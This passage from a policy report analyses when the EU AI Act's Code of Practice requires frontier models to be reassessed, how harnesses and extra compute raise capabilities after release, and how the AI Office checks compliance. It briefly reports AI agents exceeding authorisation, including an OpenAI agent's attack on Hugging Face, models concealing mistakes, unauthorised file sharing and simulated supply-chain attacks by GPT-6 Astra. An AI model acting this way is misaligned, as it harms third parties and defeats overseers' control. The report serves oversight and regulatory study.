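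The post-market monitoring duty begins at release, so it would not necessarily have covered the agent, which was internal. Commitment 9 covers the entire lifecycle. It requires companies to keep track of relevant information before they know of a problem, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they look. OpenAI still had records to search in August. But the Code doesn't set an interval for reviewing such records, so a company that reviews them once a year could take a year to become aware of an incident.

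On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing unexpected behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

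OpenAI therefore allows the most time for the most complicated cases, while the Code sets its shortest deadlines for some of the most harmful. This difference makes sense because OpenAI's reports are for the public, who need a reliable account, whereas a regulator may need to act on a rough one. OpenAI's voluntary scheme also covers behaviour that would rarely count as a serious incident. Its first six reports included cases of models concealing mistakes and agents sharing files without authorisation. These cases are evidence of a model's tendencies, and a signatory would have to consider whether they undermine its case for accepting the risks.

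### The six-month update and its exceptions

Monitoring and incident reports prompt a new assessment only if somebody finds something, but the six-month update is required regardless. Under the third paragraph of Measure 7.6, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model among its own most capable models on the market. The update requires a new full assessment and a changelog.

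The Code does not specify how many models count as a company's "most capable". A company with one flagship and several small, cheap models would probably have to provide updates only on the flagship. If a company has one model that is best at programming and another that is best at biology, it should provide updates on both, since each could pose the greater danger for a different risk.

The signatory does not need to send an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer, for every systemic risk identified.

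Read literally, the exception for unchanged models is narrow. The rule on updates after a change applies only to material changes, but this exception lacks the word "material", so a company would lose it by adding one minor tool. The Code's list of affordances and other sources of risk includes the number of users, so growth in users might also count as a change. A company would probably argue that trivial changes don't count, because requiring an update after any change would serve little purpose. The Code's recitals call for it to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which gives that argument some support.

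Proving that nothing has changed can also require much of the work that the exception is meant to save. A company can show from its records that it has not altered the weights, the system prompt, the tools or the limits on inference compute. This evidence is easy to produce and fairly strong on what the company did, but it is weaker on what the model can do, because users may have found better ways to work with the model and the first tests may have missed some of its abilities.

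A company needs many attempts to show by testing that a capability has stayed the same. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40% with reasonable confidence would take about 356 attempts with the model at each of the two dates. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which uses up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that is up to about 36 billion tokens per date. A company that claims the exception after only ten attempts would have little evidence that nothing has changed.

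The exception for an imminent successor depends on a planned release, which may not happen. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about a month before its intended release. If a company skipped an update because a successor was three weeks away and then cancelled the launch, the Code does not set a new date for the missing update. The sensible reading is that it would fall due at once, because the reason for skipping it would be gone. If the successor does appear, the older model may stop being among the company's most capable and leave the six-month cycle, even if millions of people still use it. Monitoring and the rules on material changes would continue to apply to it.

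The third exception will rarely help a company's strongest model, which tends to outscore its predecessors. It is more useful for a second model of similar ability. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because new evidence casts doubt on its safety, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

The yearly Framework assessment reviews the company's procedures and does not require retesting the model. If each release starts its own 12-month period, a company with four releases a year would have four deadlines, but could meet them all by reviewing the Framework by the earliest one.

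### A calendar for a model released on 1 March 2027

The table shows the latest dates for a model that a signatory releases on 1 March 2027, assuming the signatory notified the European Commission long before and no exception applies.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | The company confirms its Framework. The AI Office must receive it by 22 February. |
| 1 March 2027 | The company has finished the full assessment, and the AI Office has access to the Model Report. Post-market monitoring begins. |
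| 22 March 2027 | The full Model Report arrives, if the AI Office accepted the 15-day delay and an interim report. |
| 1 September 2027 | The company sends the first six-month update, after another full assessment. |
| 1 March 2028 | The second six-month update and the first yearly Framework assessment are due. |
| 1 September 2028 | The third six-month update is due, if the model is still among the company's most capable. |

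An evaluation that takes 20 business days would have to start by 4 August 2027 to finish by 1 September, and earlier to leave time to write the report. Without any other trigger, the company might therefore run no thorough tests on the model between March and late July.

Serious incidents and planned changes to the model can add deadlines. If the company learned on 10 May that its model had caused a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report would be due by 15 May and an intermediate report by 12 June. If it resolved the incident on 30 June, the final report would be due by 29 August. If the company planned a material change for 1 June, such as adding a powerful new tool, it would have to complete a full assessment before then.

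The Code does not specify whether the six months run from the release or from the last report. The exception for unchanged models is based on change since the last report, which suggests that each update starts a new six-month period. On this reading, after a full update on 1 June, the next would be due on 1 December. This avoids two assessments within three months but lets the deadlines move later. A company that delivered its first report on 22 March could count six months to 22 September and, if the AI Office agreed to another 15-day delay, deliver the update on 13 October, more than seven months after release.

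### How far the frontier moves between updates

If the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold in six months and 8-fold in twelve. Four months is between two estimates from early 2026, AISI's 4.7 months for hacking tasks and METR's 89 days for a broader set of tasks.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
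| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 89 days | 4.2 times | 17 times |

If the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every four months, and they can complete four-hour tasks on 1 March 2027, they would be able to complete tasks of about 11 hours by 1 September 2027 and 32 hours by 1 March 2028.

This trend runs across successive models, so it does not mean that the model released in March becomes 2.8 times as capable by September. Each new model that a signatory places on the EU market needs its own full assessment before release, and much of the growth in the table therefore goes through an assessment before reaching the market. The main complication is that several releases from one pre-training run can count as a single model, and a later release then needs a prior assessment only if the change is material. If a company keeps improving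 one model this way, some of the trend would fall between two of its six-month updates.

The pace matters more for the yearly review, because the Framework covers all of a company's models. At this rate, a company whose best model handles one-hour tasks would reach an eight-hour risk tier in 12 months, when the review is due. This is less of a risk for companies that release often, because they need a confirmed Framework two weeks before a release, with at least one tier beyond the new model's capabilities. A company that spends a year developing a model internally has no release to prompt a check, so its own forecast of when it will reach the next tier matters most.

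### The objection that fixed dates are not risk-based

The submission in the German lobby register opposed the second draft's proposal that companies report every six months on whether their Framework was adequate and whether they were following it. The submission called this "not risk-based" and warned that it would divert safety engineers and researchers into writing redundant documents. It proposed that companies instead report changes to their Frameworks and update Model Reports when a model's risk profile underwent a major change.

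The point about redundancy has some merit. Six months contain about 130 business days, so a 20-day evaluation takes about 15% of a team's working time in each cycle. A model that has not changed and has caused no trouble may need less attention than a new one. The fixed interval also doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so a model just below a risk tier gets the same six months as one far below it.

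The final Code partly addresses the objection. Framework assessments are yearly, or sooner if something undermines the Framework. Six-monthly updates apply only to a company's most capable models, with the three exceptions, and companies can reuse results that still hold. The rule on material changes is close to what the submission asked for, but the Code also sets a fixed interval.

The case for keeping both is that a duty that applies when the risk changes works only if the company notices the change. OpenAI had to review billions of past runs to find the Medicare breach, and until then the breach would have given it no reason to report a change in risk. A fixed date makes a company look even when it sees no reason to, and the AI Office can easily check whether the company met it.

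The choice of six months is harder to defend, because the Code gives no reason for choosing it over four or nine. Shortening the interval as a model approaches its next risk tier would address this better than abolishing the fixed date. A company could already commit to this in its Framework, since six months is only the maximum.

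## Can a released model become more capable without anyone reassessing it?

Yes, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. The Code's triggers mostly depend on the provider changing the model or noticing that something has changed. CSET describes the full assessment as something companies must do whenever they make major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. Customers can find a better way to use a model without the provider making any such decision.

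### How the same weights can do more

The easiest way to make a released model more capable is to write a better prompt. A model given a few solved examples, or asked to reason step by step, can answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. Anyone can copy a successful prompt once it is published. A provider that runs the model on its own servers may be able to see the prompts in its logs, but it can't easily tell when a new kind of prompt is bringing out a new ability.

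Tools also extend what a model can do. The provider knows which tools it sells with the model, but customers can connect others through the API. The provider then sees the text exchanged with the tool, but not necessarily what the tool controls. An instruction to add ten millilitres of a reagent looks the same in the logs whether it goes to a simulation or a laboratory robot.

The software around a model is its harness, or scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) uses the term for the system prompt, the tools the model can call, how tool output reaches the model, and how the software shortens a conversation that has grown too long. Providers write the harnesses for their own products, and API customers can write or download one.

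A provider can limit how long a model works on one answer, but a customer can keep an agent running for days by sending one request after another. A criminal with €1,000 can also buy ten times as many tokens if their price falls to a tenth, even though the model hasn't changed.

Running many copies at once can turn a rare success into a likely one. Suppose a model completes a certain cyber-attack in 5% of attempts. A provider that tests it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who runs 50 independent copies has a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. The provider can see heavy use by one account, but it may not realise that 50 accounts belong to the same person.

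Users can also fine-tune a model, which does change the weights. The provider holds the training data and the fine-tuned model if this happens on its servers, but sees neither if users fine-tune weights they have downloaded.

### The first estimate

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". They estimated how much more training compute a model without a new technique, such as access to a search engine, would have needed to match the score of a model with it. If it would have needed five times as much, the gain was 5.

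One of their examples was Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on mathematics and factual knowledge benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer's performance by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have, while using only about 0.1% of the compute originally used to train it.

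Davidson and colleagues analysed 14 examples of improvements made to models after training. Most improved performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though some techniques increased the compute needed for each answer by up to 100 times. One of the largest gains came from generating more attempts. A small version of AlphaCode, a programming model, beat a version trained with about 100 times as much compute when the small version could generate a million candidate solutions to a problem and the larger one only a thousand.

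These figures are rough. The researchers ran no experiments and relied on published papers, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that favored their techniques. Many gains were also narrow, since a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A figure can even be high because extra training compute does little for a particular benchmark, which makes any other technique look powerful. One of the researchers' extrapolations produced a gain of more than a million, and they considered some of these figures implausible.

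The estimates are also dated, because developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release. That leaves users fewer easy ways to improve the models, although nobody knows how many remain.

The finding about cost has held up better, because a modification that uses 1% of the original training compute falls far below the Commission's one-third criterion for treating the modifier as a provider. Davidson and colleagues had already warned that rules aimed at large training runs would miss cheap improvements, which many more people can afford to make.

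### How much difference the setup makes

Models clearly perform better with larger budgets for inference compute. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The Decoder reported a gain of about 22% on a set of academic questions with budgets of up to five million tokens.

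A company that stops its tests at one million tokens will therefore underestimate what its model can do. Customers can go past that limit by spending more money, without any new technique.

The evidence on harnesses is mixed. According to techUK, a British trade association, an AISI report found that better scaffolding consistently improved results on cyber tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a software engineering benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. It also cites a leaderboard where the same model's score could differ by nearly 48 percentage points between harnesses.

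Other comparisons found much smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three recent models on AI research tasks, each in three harnesses. For each model, the best score from three runs differed by no more than 0.035 between harnesses, and the models' ranking stayed the same. The harness mostly affected how consistent the runs were.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* compared switching the harness with rerunning the same test. Each changed the outcome on about 13% of the harder tasks. A few combinations of harness and model did show a real effect, including a 14-point lead for one harness with a DeepSeek model.

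The gap in scores between harnesses may also be shrinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on software tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored only between 73.2% and 77.6%, and part of that difference comes from comparing two versions of the model.

These results are compatible if most of the gain comes from replacing a poor harness with a competent one, and switching between two good ones changes little. For risk assessment, the main worry would then be that a provider tests its model in a weak setup and a customer later uses it in a normal one.

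A harness can also affect whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy itself. The harness made no significant difference to one DeepSeek model, though the evidence that the effect varies between models was only suggestive. Customers who build their own harness make these choices without the provider knowing.

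### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves, and score higher if they use fewer moves.

The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider's model. With it, the model keeps only the notes it writes down between moves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can continue without losing its earlier work.

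OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, helps to explain the difference. It describes an experiment with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

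OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their official scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. The table gives Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
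| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness. A company that set a trigger point for inference compute but not for harness changes would have missed the change that affected performance more here.

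ARC Prize tested the same model under two sets of conditions and reported both scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day, so the gap between them is not a gain over time. OpenAI already used the two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, so users of those products did not have to wait for anyone to discover them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

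Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the adapter to see how well a model performs with its provider's features. A risk assessment needs the kind of result the adapter gives, because the Code requires tests to match how people are expected to use the model. If OpenAI had added the two settings months after release, the change would have been a real gain for users, and probably a material one under the Code.

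ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup, where it could run its own code. The model wrote tools for each game, including programs that planned routes and predicted guards' movements. A developer listing Astra's tools in this setup could have included the ability to run code, but not everything the model would build with it.

### What outsiders found after release

An outside team claims to have done for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 what the adapter did for Astra. The official ARC-AGI-3 score for Opus 5 was 30.16%. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, reported 99.95% with its own harness. The developers reported this figure themselves, and if they tuned the harness on the public games, it might score lower on unseen games. If the result holds up, people outside Anthropic raised the score of an unchanged model by about 70 percentage points.

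The puzzles don't measure any dangerous skill, but the same thing could happen with a test of hacking or laboratory planning. An official result far below a risk tier would then be weak evidence that users couldn't get the model to that tier.

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release began, AISI reported that the model showed a greater tendency than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such an attack targets software that others rely on, so that the damage spreads to them. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

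OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model at launch. It had used lessons from the Hugging Face attack to build a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

The two tests rank the models in opposite order. Both can be right because they put the models in different situations, and a test modelled on a past incident may not predict the next one. AISI had tested a pre-release version, so the tendency predated the release, though the public learned of it later. If OpenAI had AISI's result before 3 September, it belonged in the full assessment. If not, it gave OpenAI reason to ask whether its own test had been too narrow, which is one of the Code's grounds for a new assessment.

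The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June followed a claimed jailbreak, not the discovery of an unknown skill. None of these cases is a confirmed example of outsiders finding a dangerous skill that the developer had tested for and missed. Such cases may be rare, or people who find them may have good reasons to keep quiet. Academic research is also an unreliable warning system. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to the configuration tested, unless it describes how the researchers drew out the ability. A model's failure in a published test may therefore mean only that the researchers used a weak setup.

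### Which triggers would apply

As written, the Code covers most of these gains. Samwald and colleagues list changes in a model's capabilities or affordances as grounds for a new assessment without specifying who must cause them, so a change customers make can count. A better public harness can also count as an improvement in testing methods, because testers can use it too. The remaining questions are whether the gain is material and whether the provider learns of it.

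| Source of the gain | Who would have to notice | When a new assessment is due, if the change is material |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adds a tool, raises the limit on inference compute or trains the model further | The provider's own product team | Before the change goes live |
| Customers fine-tune the model on the provider's servers | The provider, which holds the data and the weights | Before the change goes live if it counts as the provider's own; otherwise within a reasonable time of noticing |
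| Customers use more tokens or run many copies | The provider, from usage data | Within a reasonable time of noticing |
| Customers connect new tools or build a better harness | The customer, who need not tell the provider | Within a reasonable time of the provider finding out |
| Somebody publishes a better prompt or harness | Anyone at the provider who follows such work | Within a reasonable time of the provider finding out |
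| Users modify downloaded weights | Outsiders, if they publish what they find | Within a reasonable time of the provider finding out, which may be never |

Only the first row has a firm deadline. In most of the others, timing depends on when the provider becomes aware of the change. The Code allows for gaps in this knowledge, since signatories must document how their models fit into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware".

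Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March 2027, and a month later somebody publishes a harness that triples the model's success rate in simulated cyber-attacks. If the company notices at once and takes two months to reassess the model, it finishes in early June. If it doesn't notice, the six-month update on 1 September should detect the gain, five months after the harness was published, because the company has to test with state-of-the-art elicitation.

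That backstop could fail because a company that hasn't changed the weights, tools or limits could claim the exception for unchanged models in good faith without knowing about the new harness.

### Whether the first assessment already covers these gains

Providers can reply that they account for most of these gains before release. The elicitation that the Code requires in a full assessment includes most of the methods users later apply to get more out of a model. If a provider knows that customers already connect similar models to certain tools, and can't rule out the same use of its own model, it has to test with equivalent tools.

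The safety margin is meant to cover much of what remains. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues recommended much the same approach, advising developers to test with the best techniques available, treat the result as a lower bound and take protective measures early. Their example was an Anthropic rule from that year, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts. That rule would still have missed a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts and becomes dangerous when an attacker runs 50 copies.

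This is a strong reply for gains that are already achievable. A company that tests its model in a good harness with a large token budget leaves outsiders less to discover, and could have found the effect of the ARC-AGI-3 settings in a day or two.

The reply is weaker for techniques not yet invented. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. It also warns that a technique discovered after wide release could reveal that the model never had sufficient safeguards. Davidson and colleagues did not know how much several techniques could improve a model when combined, though they suspected diminishing returns. Without an estimate of the combined gain, a company has little basis for deciding how wide its margin should be.

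Companies don't always explain how they allow for later gains in capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one framework 25% on this point. The company tested its models with the tools and scaffolding that an attacker might use, but the assessors wanted more detail on how it accounted for improvements after training, especially for reasoning models. Users can often make these models more capable just by paying for more inference compute.

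### Models with downloadable weights

The safety margin for a model on the provider's servers has to last until the company next looks at the model and can restrict it, but if the weights are downloadable, the margin has to last as long as anyone keeps a copy. Measure 4.2 mentions withdrawing or recalling a model whose risks have become unacceptable, but removing the download page only stops new copies from that source. A new assessment can still inform the public and shape the company's next release, but it can't restore safeguards that users have removed.

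The provider also loses most of its ways of noticing capability gains. It has no logs of what users ask and no control over how much compute they use. It can find modified versions that people share on public forums and software repositories, but not those they keep private. Its monitoring duty ends when it stops offering the model, even if thousands of people still have copies.

Users of these models can also benefit from progress in other models. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a small model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks, and the fine-tuning took about 2.5% as much compute as Orca's original training. Users can fine-tune an old open model in the same way on output from models that did not exist when its developer assessed it. The technique can't improve the strongest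 existing model, because it needs output from a stronger one.

These models can also benefit from better harnesses. *Mingbird* (2026) presents one that helps small open models complete real tasks on ordinary Windows computers. None of this activity needs to pass through a provider's servers.

After a released model is modified, there may be no one who is required to reassess it. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model using little compute does not normally become its provider, and the original provider may never learn of the change. The Code's triggers for reassessment also don't bind companies that haven't signed it, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

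Openness also helps with detection, because outside researchers can test a downloaded model as often as they like, with any technique, without asking the provider for access. If a dangerous skill appears in a closed model first, defenders get some warning before an open model has it. That warning is most useful if the developer acts on it before publishing the weights. The Code lists delaying the download as one possible safeguard. The company could then watch what people achieve with the model through an API while it can still switch off their access.

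## Can the AI Office tell when an assessment was missed, and what would help?

The AI Office can spot a missed assessment fairly easily when the deadline is a date outsiders can see, such as a release. It has little chance of noticing a test a provider skipped halfway through training, or a model change the provider wrongly treated as immaterial. Nearly all its information comes from providers, and most of their reports fall due around a release.

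### What the Office receives

| What a signatory sends | When | What the Office learns about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model | Within two weeks of knowing that it meets or will meet the threshold | That a large training run is planned or under way, and its estimated compute |
| Framework and its updates | Within five business days of confirming them | Which trigger points the company has chosen |
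| Model Report | By the release, or up to 15 business days later | Which evaluations support the decision to release |
| Updated Model Report | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models | What has changed since the last report |
| Incident report | Between two and 15 days after the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | That something happened which earlier tests may have missed |
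| Other records (Measure 10.1) | Only when the Office asks | Which evaluations the company ran, and its key decisions |

Signatories do not file a separate report on the light tests they run during training. The results may appear in the Model Report if they are relevant to the company's case, but that can be months after the test, and a model that stays inside the company needs no Model Report. If the Office hears nothing during a training run, the company may have tested the model and found nothing worrying, or it may not have tested it at all.

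Measure 10.1 of the Code gives the Office a way to find out afterwards that an assessment was missed. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. A skipped test would leave a gap in these records, but the Office would notice the gap only if it asked for the records and knew which tests to expect.

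Whether the Office can tell which tests are due depends on what triggers them. If a company's Framework promises a light test at each doubling of training compute above 10^25 operations, and its notification estimates a total of 8.0 × 10^25, the Office can work out that there should be tests at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 and ask for three dated results. If the company counts in effective compute, the Office also needs the company's own estimate of how much its training methods have improved. A rule such as one test after each development phase is harder still to check, because the company decides when a phase ends.

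After release, the six-month update is the easiest duty to check, though a missing update can mean that the company relied on one of the three exceptions. The Office can look for material changes in public product announcements, but these rarely mention a higher limit on inference compute or a modest round of further training.

### From a question to a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had stronger powers than the Code gives it. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq notes that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can carry out its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can order the company to take corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict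 the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation. A company that invented a record to hide a skipped test would therefore commit a second infringement.

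For a missed assessment, the request for information is the most useful of these powers. The Office's own evaluation can show that a model is dangerous today, but not whether the company tested it earlier, and the Office can't test an earlier version unless the company saved a copy. The practical rules for such evaluations were also still being drafted in 2026. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft regulation covering how the Commission would select independent experts for them and the safeguards for companies facing a fine.

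A skipped light test would also be awkward to punish, because it would break a commitment in the company's own Framework, and the Commission can fine only for breaches of the Act. The Office would have to argue that without the test the company had failed to assess systemic risk under Article 55. That argument would be strong if the company had tested nothing for six months, but weak if it had missed one of seven checkpoints.

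The Office has some sources of information besides the providers. The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts, supports its enforcement work. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* also lists a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. The whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three for missed assessments, because a developer's staff can know whether it skipped a test during training, while customers can only report that a model behaves badly.

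So far, the main dispute has been about incidents. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". Commission officials maintained that OpenAI had told them first. Even if the officials are right, the Office knew only because OpenAI had noticed the attack and reported it.

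### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but two reports from 26 August rule that out. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) says a Commission spokesman had by then confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. She also posted about the requests on LinkedIn over the following weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).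 That weekend began on 29 August, which may explain Mondaq's mistake.

Most of the companies received questions about copyright and training data. Only some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests therefore also went to companies that had not signed the Code, since no large Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, is a signatory.

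In its safety questions, the Office asked how companies protect their models against theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not mention trigger points or the timing of tests during training. The additional questions on Article 55 that Mätzler describes may have covered them. If they didn't, the Office did not ask about the part of the Code where it receives the least information.

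The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company is legally obliged to answer, but if it doesn't, the Commission can send a second request before imposing a fine, according to Euractiv. That gives a slow company more time to respond.

ECO reported that the companies replied and that the Office was still analysing their answers in early November. Neither the companies nor the Office has published them. The second round of questions, which went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, was mainly about the summer's incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the Code's monitoring duty will produce fewer of the warnings that should lead to a new assessment.

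The replies to the second round arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, exactly three months after the first requests, and no formal proceedings had followed by early December. Three months is quick for a regulator using a new power for the first time. But if the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about two thirds in three months, so a company may have stronger models than the ones that prompted the questions by the time the Office has read the answers.

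An open letter to the European Council from three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urges EU leaders to support the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Its more important point for timing, as Uuk summarises it, is that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The letter calls for the EU to be able to verify these declarations, for example on compute use and evaluation results. If the Office could check compute itself, it could calculate when a company's compute triggers should have applied without relying on the company's account of its training run.

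### Evaluators inside the company

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on "embedded evaluations", planned for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines these as assessments by qualified outsiders who get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office will choose participants based on their proposals, then circulate a combined document for comment before the workshop.

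An ordinary outside evaluator receives a nearly finished model, tests it for a few weeks and leaves. An embedded evaluator could see that a company had passed a trigger point without testing, or that a product team was about to raise a limit on inference compute without telling the people responsible for risk. Unlike a stricter schedule, this would cover models that never leave the company and let somebody from outside the company see whether changes really are immaterial.

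How much of this happens depends on details that the AI Office has left open. It asks whether evaluators' access should be continuous, fixed-term or periodic. Periodic visits would work for reviewing records, but a company could complete a training run without an evaluator present. Two evenly spaced four-week visits a year, for example, would leave two gaps of 22 weeks, and a 90-day run fits inside either. The Office also asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, logs of internal use and incident records, and whether they should have advance notice of new training methods. Advance notice matters a great deal for timing, because a new method can suddenly make assessments scheduled by compute too infrequent.

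Access to logs would not be enough without good tools for searching them. Anthropic found breaches of three organisations among more than 140,000 evaluation runs. If each breach had happened in a single run, an evaluator who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding a breach, and would have needed to read nearly 29,000 for an even chance.

The call also cites a white paper by GovAI and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models, as examples of the approach. It cites the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* as illustrations of what a proposal could cover. Some of these organisations would be natural candidates for the work. Apollo Research, for instance, has already tested models with OpenAI. The experience of such organisations is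 a reason to listen to them, but the Office also needs views from people who would not get the contracts.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised something similar. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. These pledges are voluntary, and the companies can interpret them generously or narrowly. An embedded evaluator with access only to models that are ready for release would add little to what the Code already requires.

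Confidentiality is the most obvious objection. An evaluator with this much access learns about training methods and release plans that rivals would pay for, and each additional person with access to a model's weights makes them easier to steal. Companies will want to control what evaluators publish. The AI Office asks on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate what is missing and whether that affects the conclusions. Including this information would take almost no effort and make it much harder for a company to quietly remove an embarrassing finding.

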